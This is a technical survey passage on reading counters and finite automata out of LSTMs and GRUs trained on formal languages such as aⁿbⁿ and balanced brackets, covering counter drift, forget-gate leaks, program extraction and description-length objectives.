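The second step is slightly circular because it uses the phases, which are control states and aren't known until the fifth step. One can start by grouping by symbol alone. If a cell's changes on b then fall into two tight groups instead of one, there are probably two phases.

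The third step matters when a counter goes up and down by different amounts. For strings of m a's followed by 2m b's, a cell might go up by 1.4 at each a and down by 0.7 at each b. The step size is then 0.7, and the updates are +2 and −1.

The fifth step borrows from older methods of extracting a DFA. In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) clustered the hidden states of LSTMs trained on variations of the Reber grammar, a small regular grammar. On aⁿbⁿ, the same approach would produce a new cluster for every count unless you set the counters aside first.

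### A worked example for aⁿbⁿ

Suppose an LSTM with three cells has learned aⁿbⁿ from accept-or-reject labels. The cell values below are invented and show a run on `aabbaab`, a string outside the language.

| Symbol read | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 1 ÷ 0.70 | Count | Control state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | q_a |
| a | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1 | q_a |
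| a | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2 | q_a |
| b | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 1 | q_b |
| b | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | q_b |
| a | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1 | q_r |
| a | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 2.03 | 2 | q_r |
| b | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1 | q_r |

Cell 1 is the counter, since it rises by 0.69 to 0.71 at every a and falls by 0.69 or 0.70 at every b. Its average change is +0.70 on a and −0.693 on b, so 0.70 is close enough to use as the step size.

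The joint values of cells 2 and 3 form three clusters, near (0, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.9). The network is in the first cluster until it reads a b, in the second while it reads b's, and in the third once an a has followed a b. These clusters are the control states q_a, q_b and q_r.

With three control states, two symbols and two results of the zero test, there are twelve combinations to fill in. This run covers seven of them, and the strings `b`, `abb`, `aaba`, `abbaa` and `abbab` supply the other five. Suppose that the zero test never affects the next state, and that the network accepts only when it is in q_b with a count of zero. The finished table is then:

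| Control state | On a | On b | Answer if the count is 0 | Answer otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_a | stay, count +1 | go to q_b, count −1 | reject | reject |
| q_b | go to q_r, count +1 | stay, count −1 | accept | reject |
| q_r | stay, count +1 | stay, count −1 | reject | reject |

This is the three-state counter machine for aⁿbⁿ, and it is correct for every n. In the invented network, though, each b subtracts 0.007 less than each a adds, so after n of each, the cell holds 0.007n instead of zero. Past n = 50, this leftover is more than half a step, so dividing by the step size and rounding gives a count of 1 where the table gives 0. The length at which the two first disagree is a rough limit on how far the table describes the network.

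If the network learned to predict next symbols from valid strings alone, its training data never contained an a after a b. Training therefore doesn't determine what its cells do in that case, and there may be no cluster for q_r. The table has two control states, and each entry in its answer columns is a set of symbols. At the start, in q_a with the count at zero, the set contains only a. Later in q_a it contains a and b. In q_b it contains b while the count is above zero, and only the end marker once the count reaches zero. The machine rejects a string if any of the string's symbols is not in the set predicted at that point.

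### A network with known counters

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes LSTMs with hand-set weights, which can be used to test the procedure because the correct answer is known. The simplest has one unit. Its gates are always saturated, and its candidate is tanh(u) for a and −tanh(u) for b, where the designer chooses u. With u = 0.5, the procedure should find a single control state and one counter with a step size of 0.462.

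This network outputs True if the final count is at least 1 and False otherwise. A zero test gives the same result for +1 and −1, so the answer table for a network like this needs separate columns for negative, zero and positive counts. A simplified counter machine can still reproduce the behaviour by storing the sign in its control state, because the sign can only change when the count passes through zero.

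A larger network of the same kind has seven counters, and some of their updates depend on what came earlier in the string. One counter goes up at a `b` only if an `a` has already appeared, so its value after `aaabbc` is two steps. Grouping its changes on `b` by symbol alone would mix zeros with full steps, so they must also be grouped by phase to be uniform within each group.

### Counting cells in trained networks

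Trained LSTMs often contain cells that behave this way. Most of the evidence comes from plots of cell values over time, in which researchers identify the counters by eye.

Weiss and colleagues plotted all ten cell values of their LSTMs. They ran the aⁿbⁿ network on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, far beyond the range in which it classifies correctly. It gave the wrong answer, but the plot clearly shows it counting by the right rule, with an error that builds up. They illustrate the error with a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by only 0.98. From accuracy alone, a reader would have concluded that the network had no rule for strings of this length.

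For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Weiss and colleagues used a string with n = 100 and identified two counting cells, as many as the counter machine for that language needs. The GRU plots were much harder to read. On aⁿbⁿ, some of the GRU's values may have counted over a limited range, but they became erratic at around the 1,750th symbol, and the aⁿbⁿcⁿ plot was even less clear. The plots cover only one network for each combination of language and architecture. Weiss and colleagues wrote the paper's three-state machine for aⁿbⁿ from the definition of the language, not from the cell values.

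Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, come closer to showing a complete machine. They trained two-unit LSTMs to predict the next symbol of aⁿbⁿ, with n from 1 to 10. Their best network had peephole connections, which let the gates read the cell state directly, and it still worked at n above 10,000. Because each network had only two cells, Fun et al. could plot its whole cell state as a point on a plane.

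Each a moves the point down by about 0.4. Each b moves it up by one step, and the first b also shifts it sideways. When the point is back near its starting height, the network predicts the end marker. The vertical position therefore represents the count, and the horizontal position represents the phase. Dividing the height by −0.4 and naming the two horizontal positions q_a and q_b would give the table in the worked example, except for the q_r row, which would be missing because the network was trained only on valid strings.

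The same paper plots a GRU with two units, which also shifts sideways at the first b, but its steps shrink as it reads more a's. The change at each a therefore depends on the count, so the GRU would fail the second step of the procedure.

In aⁿbⁿ the count changes direction only once, so a cell that rises in the first half of a string and falls in the second can look like a counter. The shuffle languages are a stricter test because the depth of each bracket type can go up and down any number of times. Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs with eight units on Shuffle-6, which has six bracket types, using 30,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The network had to predict which symbols could come next, namely any opening bracket and the closing bracket of every type with a depth above zero.

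In a network with perfect test accuracy, plots of the cell values alongside the six true depths show that six of the eight units followed the depths closely, one for each bracket type. It's hard to see how six cells could each follow a different depth through many changes of direction by accident. The matching counter machine needs only one control state, because the six zero tests determine which of the 2⁶ = 64 possible sets to predict.

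Suzgun and colleagues also tried the smallest networks that could work. An LSTM with one unit learned Dyck-1 and one with two units learned Shuffle-2, so each network had one cell for each counter its language requires. The counter is easy to read out of the one-unit network because only one cell can hold the count.

In some of their networks, certain cells counted the total length of the input. Such a cell passes every test in the procedure because it changes by the same amount at every symbol. But the correct answer in a shuffle language depends only on the depths, so a length counter would be an unnecessary part of the machine unless the network had learned to use it. Plots can't show whether the network uses the counter, because they show only how a cell's value changes over time.

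### When several cells share a count

A network can also spread one count over several cells, so no single cell may look like a good counter. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (2018) describes an LSTM with 100 units that read 300 symbols and had to recall the middle one, which it could do by counting to the middle. The whole cell state predicted the position in the string with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. The best single unit reached 0.919 and the next best 0.901.

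Neither figure is high enough to recover exact counts by rounding, which requires an error below half a position. If the positions are spread evenly from 1 to 300, an R² of 0.919 leaves a typical error of about 25 positions, and 0.998 leaves about 4.

An invented example shows how sharing works. Let n be the count and let p be the phase, with p = 0 before the first b and p = 1 from then on. Suppose that cell 1 holds 2n + p and cell 2 holds n + p. On `aabb` the cells behave as follows:

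| Symbol read | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 − Cell 2 | 2 × Cell 2 − Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither cell ends at zero, and cell 2 does not change on the first b, but the last two columns still recover the count and the phase exactly. They describe the same point as the two cell values, in a different basis.

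Copying a single cell from one run to another does not transfer the count in such a network. For example, cell 1 holds 4 after `aa`. Copying that value into the state after `aabb` leaves the two cells at 4 and 1, which translates to a count of 3 and a phase of −2, a state that no input string produces.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks on a task close to aⁿbⁿ with a marker in the middle. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols and then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end marker. In one LSTM of size 20, two units tracked the count closely in the plots. Grant and colleagues copied the values of both units from a run on one string into a run on another. If the two units held the count, the network should have continued the second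 run with the count from the first. It did so in only 39.9% of trials, and its errors followed no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one.

They then looked for a better basis. They converted the network's state h into new coordinates z using an invertible matrix X and a vector b:

```
z = X(h + b)
```

For an LSTM, h here includes both the hidden and the cell values. They trained X and b so that copying one chosen coordinate of z from one run to another and then converting back to h would transfer the count. Copying a single coordinate succeeded in 82.6% of trials for the count and 84.7% for the phase.

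The count coordinate moves in steps that are close to whole numbers, with one irregularity. It takes an extra step at the trigger, and the first response symbol moves it back by two. The extracted machine's update table would have to include this as a special case, but the machine would still recognize the same language because the two deviations cancel.

GRUs contained similar count coordinates, although their individual units are hard to read. The numbers in these experiments went no higher than 20. In a GRU with 128 units, copying the count worked less well for larger counts and when the two counts were far apart. Grant and colleagues therefore describe the number variables as graded, somewhere between a continuous quantity and a discrete symbol, a property that rounding hides.

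### More than one correct machine

The choice of basis can affect which machine one finds. Grant and colleagues first restricted X to rotations, which keep the coordinate axes at right angles. This worked well for networks that saw different symbols in the two halves of the string, but poorly for GRUs trained with the same symbol in both halves, whereas a general linear map succeeded in over 95% of trials.

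The general map also succeeded in over 95% of trials with a different program, which keeps separate totals for the demonstration and response symbols and stops when they are equal. The single up-and-down count is the difference between those totals, so a linear map can construct it from them. Grant and colleagues accept that a high score with a general map is weaker evidence for any one program. It still shows that a person can recover the variables and use them to control the network.

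Integer counters have this ambiguity even in exact arithmetic. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, one machine might count a's minus b's and b's minus c's, while another counts a's minus b's and a's minus c's. Adding the first machine's two counters gives a's minus c's, and both machines accept when the letters are in order and both counters are at zero. The cell values alone therefore cannot show that one machine is right and the other wrong. We can still find that the network keeps two independent counters, but the choice of which two quantities to call the counters is partly a matter of convenience.

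### From a network to a program automatically

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automates most of these steps. Its system, MIPS, takes a task defined by examples, trains a recurrent network on it and outputs a Python program. The networks update their state with a small feed-forward ReLU network instead of an LSTM cell.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that makes no errors on the test data. Of the tasks this search could solve, 16 needed only one state value.

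MIPS then simplifies the weights with a linear change of basis, which can make a network's recurrent matrix much simpler without changing its outputs. For example, one network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. The program MIPS extracted without this simplification had five variables that fed into one another, with constants such as 198, −11 and 483. After simplification, each variable just passed its value to the next, and the output was their sum.

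The next stage corresponds to finding a step size and rounding. MIPS searches for a matrix A and a vector b such that every recorded state is close to Ak + b, where k is a list of integers. In one dimension, it finds the greatest common divisor of the gaps between values. Michaud and colleagues use the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 as an example. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. In higher dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes that the points span.

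Noise in real values would ruin an exact calculation. The greatest common divisor of 0.71 and 0.69 is 0.01, although both are clearly approximations of 0.7. MIPS therefore treats any remainder below a threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.05, the remainder of 0.02 counts as zero and the step size is 0.69. MIPS tries many thresholds and keeps the result that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining error.

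Finally, MIPS looks for formulas that give the next integers and the output. If a rule is linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. Otherwise it tries every formula of up to six symbols. One available operation returns 1 for zero and 0 for any other input, which is the zero test of a counter machine.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that used lists of 10 or 20 numbers, and it solved 32. One success was the running total of a list, which is a counter that goes up by each number it reads. Another was binary addition, for which MIPS found the standard method of carrying a digit. The researchers used the verification tool Dafny to prove that this program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof does not extend to the network the program came from.

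MIPS did not solve the task closest to Dyck-1, in which the network must decide after each symbol whether the brackets so far are balanced. It also failed on the task of counting the even numbers in a list. Both trained networks were perfect on the test data, so the failure was in the extraction.

Michaud and colleagues describe two general causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity gives a few states the wrong integer, so no short formula fits the resulting lookup table, though a person could often still see the intended rule. Other networks store information in continuous values that do not form a lattice, as happened when the task was to report which number had appeared most often so far.

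Their successful networks usually stored n integers in n dimensions, but along directions that were not at right angles, and with a constant offset. They suggest that training produces such encodings because there are many more of them than tidy ones, and a linear layer decodes both equally well. If the same is true of LSTMs, cells that each hold one clean count, as in the Shuffle-6 network, may be the exception in networks with more units than they need.

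## How far learned counters count before they fail

An LSTM does not round its cell values, so small errors carry over from one symbol to the next and, on a long enough string, add up to a wrong answer. Rounding removes these errors when someone extracts a counter from the network.

### Failure points on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on strings with n up to 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. They stopped once a network made no mistakes on held-out examples, then looked for the lengths at which it failed:

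| Network | Language | Behaviour as n grows | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | aⁿbⁿ | Correct to n = 256, then rejects aⁿbⁿ and accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ | 100% |
| GRU | aⁿbⁿ | Accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ above n = 38 and aⁿbⁿ⁺² above n = 97; rejects aⁿbⁿ above n = 198 | 87.0% |
| LSTM | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Correct to n = 100, then also accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹cⁿ; rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ above n = 120 | 98.6% |
| GRU | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Already accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹²; rejects aⁿbⁿcⁿ above n = 63 | 86.9% |

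The accuracies come from 1,000 test strings per language. Each string had a random n, up to 200 for aⁿbⁿ and 150 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and each letter's count was within 2 of n. The LSTM's perfect score on aⁿbⁿ therefore covers only strings too short to show its failure after n = 256. Both GRUs made mistakes within the range of their training data.

### The drift calculation

Weiss and colleagues blame the LSTMs' failures on gates that do not fully saturate. In their illustration, with steps of +0.99 and −0.98, the cell holds 0.01n instead of zero after n of each letter. Suppose that the network accepts when the cell is within half a step, or 0.49, of zero:

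| n | Cell after aⁿbⁿ | Cell after aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ | String accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | −0.78 | aⁿbⁿ |
| 48 | 0.48 | −0.50 | aⁿbⁿ |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.48 | aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ |

From about n = 49, the network accepts one b too many. The real LSTM began doing the same after n = 256. For drift to reach half a step there, the mismatch must be about 0.5/256, or 0.002 of a step for each pair of a and b. The mismatch in the illustration is five times as large.

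The accepting range can be wider than one step. Between n = 100 and n = 120, the aⁿbⁿcⁿ LSTM accepted both strings with the right number of b's and strings with one b too many, so its range must have included two neighbouring counts.

### Leaks in the forget gate

A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different error. If the gate is 1 − ε, each new symbol also shrinks the stored count by a fraction ε, so large counts lose more than small ones. With steps of exactly +1 and −1, the cell's value after aⁿbⁿ is

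```
−(1 − fⁿ)² / (1 − f)  ≈  −εn²      where f = 1 − ε
```

The error from a leak grows with the square of n, while drift grows in proportion to n. A counter that has to reach n = 100 can tolerate a leak of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but one that has to reach n = 1,000 can tolerate only 5 × 10⁻⁷. A leak also brings the count back to zero too early, so the network accepts strings with too few b's. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM accepted strings with too many b's, which suggests that unequal steps were the main cause of its errors.

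### Brackets and very long strings

In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained single-unit networks on Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. After each symbol, the network had to predict which brackets could come next. The results below are averages over ten networks of each type, which for ReLU were the best 10 of 30.

| Network | Strings of 52–100 symbols with no errors | First error in strings of 1,000 symbols |
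|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | position 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | position 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | position 473 |

One ReLU network got 4% of the 1,000-symbol strings completely right. Every other network got none right.

The average of 917 overstates how well the LSTMs count. The correct prediction depends only on whether the count is zero, so a wrong count usually goes unnoticed until the true count is close to zero. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set of the same kind, in which the count was zero at only 0.2% of positions, or about two per string. The maximum nesting depth of each string averaged 56. Many of the LSTMs may have failed at the first position where a wrong count could change the prediction.

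The 2022 study also used strings that repeat j opening brackets followed by j closing brackets, up to a total of 2,000 symbols. With j = 500, the count first returns to zero at position 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before that point, and the GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that the LSTMs' downward steps were larger than their upward ones. A leak would also explain the early failures, and it fits their finding that the LSTMs did better when j was small. With a leak, each repetition adds an error of about −εj², so 1,000/j repetitions add up to about −1,000εj. Unequal steps alone would give the same total for every j.

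Some learned counters keep working far beyond their training range. Fun and colleagues trained 20 networks of each type on aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to 10. The best ordinary LSTM reached n = 32 and the best GRU reached 40. Among the LSTMs with peephole connections, 2 of the 20 were still correct when testing stopped at n = 100,100, though the next best reached only 433. If a network fails once its accumulated error reaches half a counting step, the mismatch between counting up and counting down in those two networks was below 5 millionths of a step per a-b pair.

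Rounding may have helped them, because it can make two slightly unequal steps exactly equal when the cell's value is large. With steps of about 0.4, the cell would be near 40,000 at n = 100,000. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are about 0.0039 apart, so steps of 0.4 and 0.3999 both round to 102 times this spacing.

### When the hidden state hides the count

Even when the cell counts accurately, the network can give a wrong answer if the hidden state compresses the count too much for the classifier to read. A counter that ends at zero on correct strings avoids this problem, but training may produce one that ends at another value. If correct strings end at 5 and near misses at 4, the classifier has to distinguish hidden-state values of 0.9999 and 0.9993.

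Dave and colleagues compared their LSTMs with second-order recurrent networks, which have a separate weight for every combination of an input entry and a state entry but no additive cell state. They trained ten networks of each type and tested them on strings longer than those in training. They also trained LSTMs in which only the classifier could change and the recurrent weights kept their random initial values. Mean accuracies on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with standard deviations, were:

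| Strings to reject | LSTM | Second-order network | LSTM with random recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 99.3 ± 0.3% | 99.3 ± 0.5% | 93.1 ± 2.5% |
| Correct strings with up to a quarter of the symbols edited | 90.2 ± 15.3% | 97.3 ± 0.4% | 78.6 ± 1.5% |
| Near misses such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ | 74.4 ± 13.2% | 82.1 ± 3.3% | 74.5 ± 0.7% |

On near misses, fully trained LSTMs did no better on average than LSTMs with random recurrent weights, although the best fully trained one reached 87.5%. When the strings to reject were random, an LSTM with untrained recurrent weights still scored 93%, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a network has learned a counter. Three other ways of setting the initial weights did not solve the problem, with mean accuracies between 68% and 79% on near misses for aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ.

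The accuracies alone do not show whether a counter saturated, drifted or was never learned. Plots of one LSTM's states on Dyck-1 show another problem, in which the cell state changes steadily through a run of opening brackets but the count collapses when a closing bracket arrives. Dave and colleagues attribute this collapse to a training objective that acts on the cell state only through the hidden state.

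### Why training leaves the error in place

A counter with a mismatch of 0.004 of a step per pair is off by only 0.4 of a step at n = 100, so it still classifies every string up to there correctly. It fails at n = 125, where the error reaches half a step. A network trained on n up to 100 can therefore reach perfect training accuracy with any mismatch below 0.005. The loss may still fall a little if the mismatch shrinks, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as the classifier becoming more confident.

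The conditions for an exact counter are much stricter. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, derive them for a network with one linear unit:

```
h ← U·h + a     after an opening bracket
h ← U·h + b     after a closing bracket
```

They prove that h ends at zero on exactly the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order, if and only if a = −b and U = 1. The string `()` must end at zero, so b = −Ua. Both `(())` and `()()` must also end at zero, and subtracting one equation from the other gives b − a = U(b − a). Either U = 1, which makes a = −b, or a = b. If a = b, then U = −1, and the network wrongly accepts `((`.

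Both conditions are exact equalities, so a tiny change in U alone, or in the ratio of a to b, makes the counter fail at some string length. El-Naggar and colleagues trained such networks to decide whether a string had more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equal numbers of each. On strings of 50 symbols, networks without a bias term averaged 51% when trained on strings of length 2, 67% when trained on length 4 and 86% when trained on length 8. Longer training strings brought the weights closer to the two conditions, but the weights generally did not meet them.

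The standard losses can even be lower for a worse counter. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues set the weights of a single unit in a ReLU network to exact values and measured the loss at nearby settings. The exact counter got furthest through long strings before making an error, but neither squared error nor cross-entropy was lowest at the exact weights. When they trained networks from those weights with cross-entropy, the first error came at position 844 on average in Dyck-1 strings of 1,000 symbols, almost the same as for networks that started from random weights (848).

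One likely reason is that a correct answer can still have a high loss. For a count of zero, the exact network's output was σ(−0.5), or 0.38. This is correct because it is below the 0.5 threshold, but its cross-entropy is 0.47. Changing the weights to make the output more confident lowers the loss, even if it makes the steps unequal.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether a perfect LSTM counter is an optimum of the usual training objectives. They built a three-unit LSTM by hand that gives the correct next-symbol probabilities for aⁿbⁿ at every n. They compared it with LSTMs of the same size trained with 3,360 combinations of settings.

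The best trained LSTM was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it accepted aⁿbⁿ⁻¹. Its training strings had n up to 21, and most were short because the probability of each further pair was 0.7, so fewer than 3% of strings reached n = 10. Lan and colleagues had picked this network for its performance on n from 22 to 71, and it first failed at a value only two above that range.

Both networks had a cross-entropy of about 0.358 on the training data. Another trained network scored slightly better, at 0.357, but its test accuracy was only 65%. Adding a standard penalty on large weights put the perfect hand-built network at a disadvantage, because it uses large weights to saturate its gates. These penalties add up either the absolute values of the weights (L1) or their squares (L2). With the weakest L2 penalty, the best score near the perfect network was about 37,000, against 42 near the trained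 one. Lan and colleagues conclude that the perfect counter is not an optimum of cross-entropy, either alone or with these penalties.

*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) similarly shows that, under certain conditions, all linear recurrent networks with the lowest possible training loss respond to inputs in the same way up to the training length but can differ beyond it. A network that generalises to longer inputs can therefore have the same training loss as one that doesn't.

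*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) explains why such networks cannot repair errors. An update that halves an error of 0.02 also halves the distance between counts 3 and 4, so the network must leave errors at full size to keep all the counts apart. A network whose update depends on its state can, in principle, shrink errors and still keep the counts apart. An LSTM's gates depend on its state, but only through tanh(c), which is nearly the same for all large counts.

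### Objectives that favour exact counters

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, offers a different way to penalise complexity. It adds up the number of bits needed to describe the network and the number needed to describe the training data with the network's help:

```
total = |H| + |D:H|
```

Lan and colleagues compute the first term by writing each weight as a fraction and counting the bits in its numerator and denominator. A large weight can therefore take fewer bits than a small one if its fraction is simpler. In this code 1/10 takes about 13 bits and 1,117/50,000 takes 57. The second term is the usual cross-entropy.

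Under this objective, the hand-built LSTM scored about 3,900 and the trained network about 5,900, where lower is better. The hand-built LSTM had the best score in the region Lan and colleagues searched, but they varied the weights along only two random directions, so a flawed network elsewhere could still score better.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the MDL score, because the number of bits changes in jumps. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters networks and keeps those that score better. The search found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿb²ⁿ, among other languages. These networks were simple enough for the researchers to prove that their perfect accuracy holds for inputs of any length. In practice, they can still count only until the number format can no longer register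 an increment.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether a search keeps a perfect network that it already has. They put one into the starting population of an evolutionary search and compared four objectives. This table shows how far the test cross-entropy of the final network was above the theoretical optimum:

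| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |

These figures are a poor measure of how far each network can count, because the test weights each string by its probability. For aⁿbⁿ at n = 50, that probability is less than one in a hundred million, so a network can fail completely on long strings and still have only a small excess.

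MDL does not guarantee an exact machine either. For Dyck-2, the search replaced the perfect network with one that took 252 fewer bits to describe but fitted the training data slightly worse. With only 500 training strings, the shorter description outweighed the worse fit. Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from perfect weights on the three counting languages. Training moved the networks away from those weights with L1, L2 or no penalty, although without a penalty the test cross-entropy rose by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

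Researchers have not yet shown the same benefit in transformers, although *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that description-length objectives with strong theoretical guarantees exist for them.

### Newer recurrent networks

Newer designs count further, though still imperfectly. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) tests xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM with a larger memory. At length 2,048, the version built only from accumulating blocks scored 0.892 on aⁿbⁿ and 0.932 on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but it failed every task that required tracking a finite automaton's state, such as parity.

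Some networks that fail on long strings still contain an exact machine. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studies linear recurrent networks on state-tracking tasks, including parity. Networks with a term that adds the current input to the state worked at the training length of 32 but failed on longer strings. Setting this term to zero after training restored exact behaviour in 18 of 20 runs, without retraining. A counter could not be repaired this way, because it uses the additive term to count.

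### Comparing the rounded machine with the network

Rounding the cell plays a similar role for a counter. Rounding the cell of Weiss and colleagues' aⁿbⁿ LSTM should give the three-state counter machine, which recognises the language better than the network does. Their outputs can match only up to n = 256.

Dividing half a step by the mismatch per pair gives an estimate of this range. Leaks and the classifier's threshold can both change the result, so measuring the range requires running the machine and the network on the same strings, including near misses. Weiss and colleagues' GRU would appear to work up to n = 198 if tested only on correct strings, but it starts accepting strings with an extra b at n = 39. For Dyck-1, the test strings must also vary in nesting depth, because a leak does more damage to deep strings than to shallow ones of the same length.

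One could also build the error into the machine. For steps of +0.99 and −0.98, a counter that adds 99 for each a, subtracts 98 for each b and accepts any final value between −49 and 49 reproduces the drift. This machine has to compare the final value with −49 and 49, which a zero test does not do, and it makes the rule for aⁿbⁿ harder to see. The rounded machine shows the rule clearly but leaves out the failure, which matters when checking whether the rounded machine still describes the network.

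## Inferring a grammar from a series of growing finite automata

Reading a counter out of a cell requires finding the count among the network's internal values. Another approach starts from the series of growing DFAs that L* produces from a network that has learned aⁿbⁿ or balanced brackets. If each step adds the same piece, the rule for adding it describes the language better than any single DFA in the series.

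### One automaton for each depth

Weiss and colleagues ran their extraction method on a GRU and an LSTM that had learned balanced parentheses, with the letters a to z allowed anywhere in the string. Each network had two layers of 50 units. They were trained on nearly 45,000 strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep, and both reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Weiss and colleagues limited extraction to 400 seconds per network.

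The first DFA proposed for the LSTM wrongly accepted `))`. Each later one was correct up to some depth, and the next counterexample was a string one level deeper. A DFA for depth d has d + 2 states, counting the reject state. These are some of the steps, with the search times that Weiss and colleagues give in the 2024 journal version of their paper:

| DFA correct to depth | States | Next counterexample | Time to find it |
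|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | `(())` | 1.6 s |
| 2 | 4 | `((()))` | 3.1 s |
| 4 | 6 | five deep | 3.4 s |
| 6 | 8 | seven deep | 6.3 s |
| 8 | 10 | nine deep | 14.0 s |

L* ran out of time while it was working the last counterexample into a new DFA.

The GRU's series also reached depth 8. The search then found a string with unbalanced brackets that the GRU accepted, and the next DFA was more complicated and no longer matched balanced brackets to any depth. The series therefore showed both the rule the GRU had learned and a point where the GRU stopped following it, which its perfect training accuracy had not shown.

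The journal version repeats the experiment with an LSTM trained to predict the next symbol of aⁿbⁿ. The series of DFAs reached n = 20, where the DFA has 42 states, and ended because of the time limit rather than an error in the network. Finding each counterexample took less than 5 seconds, but building the last three DFAs with L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds.

The steps are this small because of how Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples. They divide the network's state space into a few regions, treat the regions as the states of a rough DFA, and compare this DFA with the one that L* proposes. When the two DFAs classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on that string. If the DFA from L* is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the rough DFA is wrong, they split one of its regions and continue. When they have several counterexamples, they return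 the shortest, because long ones often made the DFAs much larger without making them much more general.

Random strings work far less well because few contain correctly nested brackets. With random counterexamples, the series reached only depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, and one counterexample took almost four minutes to find. Weiss and colleagues also tried sampling strings from a network's own predictions, using a GRU trained on Dyck-3. The first counterexample had 57 symbols and combined many kinds of nesting, and L* had not finished its next DFA when the 400 seconds ran out.

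### Growth without a counter

A growing series does not prove that the network counts. If a network has learned a regular language badly, L* keeps adding states to account for the network's mistakes. Weiss and colleagues found this in several networks with perfect accuracy on their training and test data. The last row of the table comes from the journal version and concerns LSTMs that were only 74% accurate on average.

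| Regular language | States in the correct DFA | States in the extracted DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | 7 | 118 |
| Simple email addresses | 13 | 134 |
| Lists in a simplified JSON format, without nesting | 6 | 441 |
| Ten randomly generated languages | 10 | 810 on average |

For the language of digits, L* proposed the correct DFA within 10 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted `aca11`. Later counterexamples included `blw11`, `drxr11` and `elrs11`, which the network also wrongly accepted. Each counterexample led L* to add states for errors that followed no common rule.

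More time helps only a little in such cases. When Weiss and colleagues raised the time limit for the random languages from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the average DFA grew from 116 to 810 states, but its agreement with the network rose only from about 85% to 90%.

Growth in a series of DFAs is evidence of a counter or a stack only if it follows a rule. For example, the DFAs for balanced parentheses gain one state per step, always attached in the same way at the deepest level. Even then, the evidence covers only the depths that the series has reached, because a network that stops counting at 30 produces the same DFAs up to that depth as one that keeps counting. The series also doesn't show how the network stores the count, since an LSTM cell that goes up by one and a tanh network that uses ever smaller distances would lead to the same DFAs.

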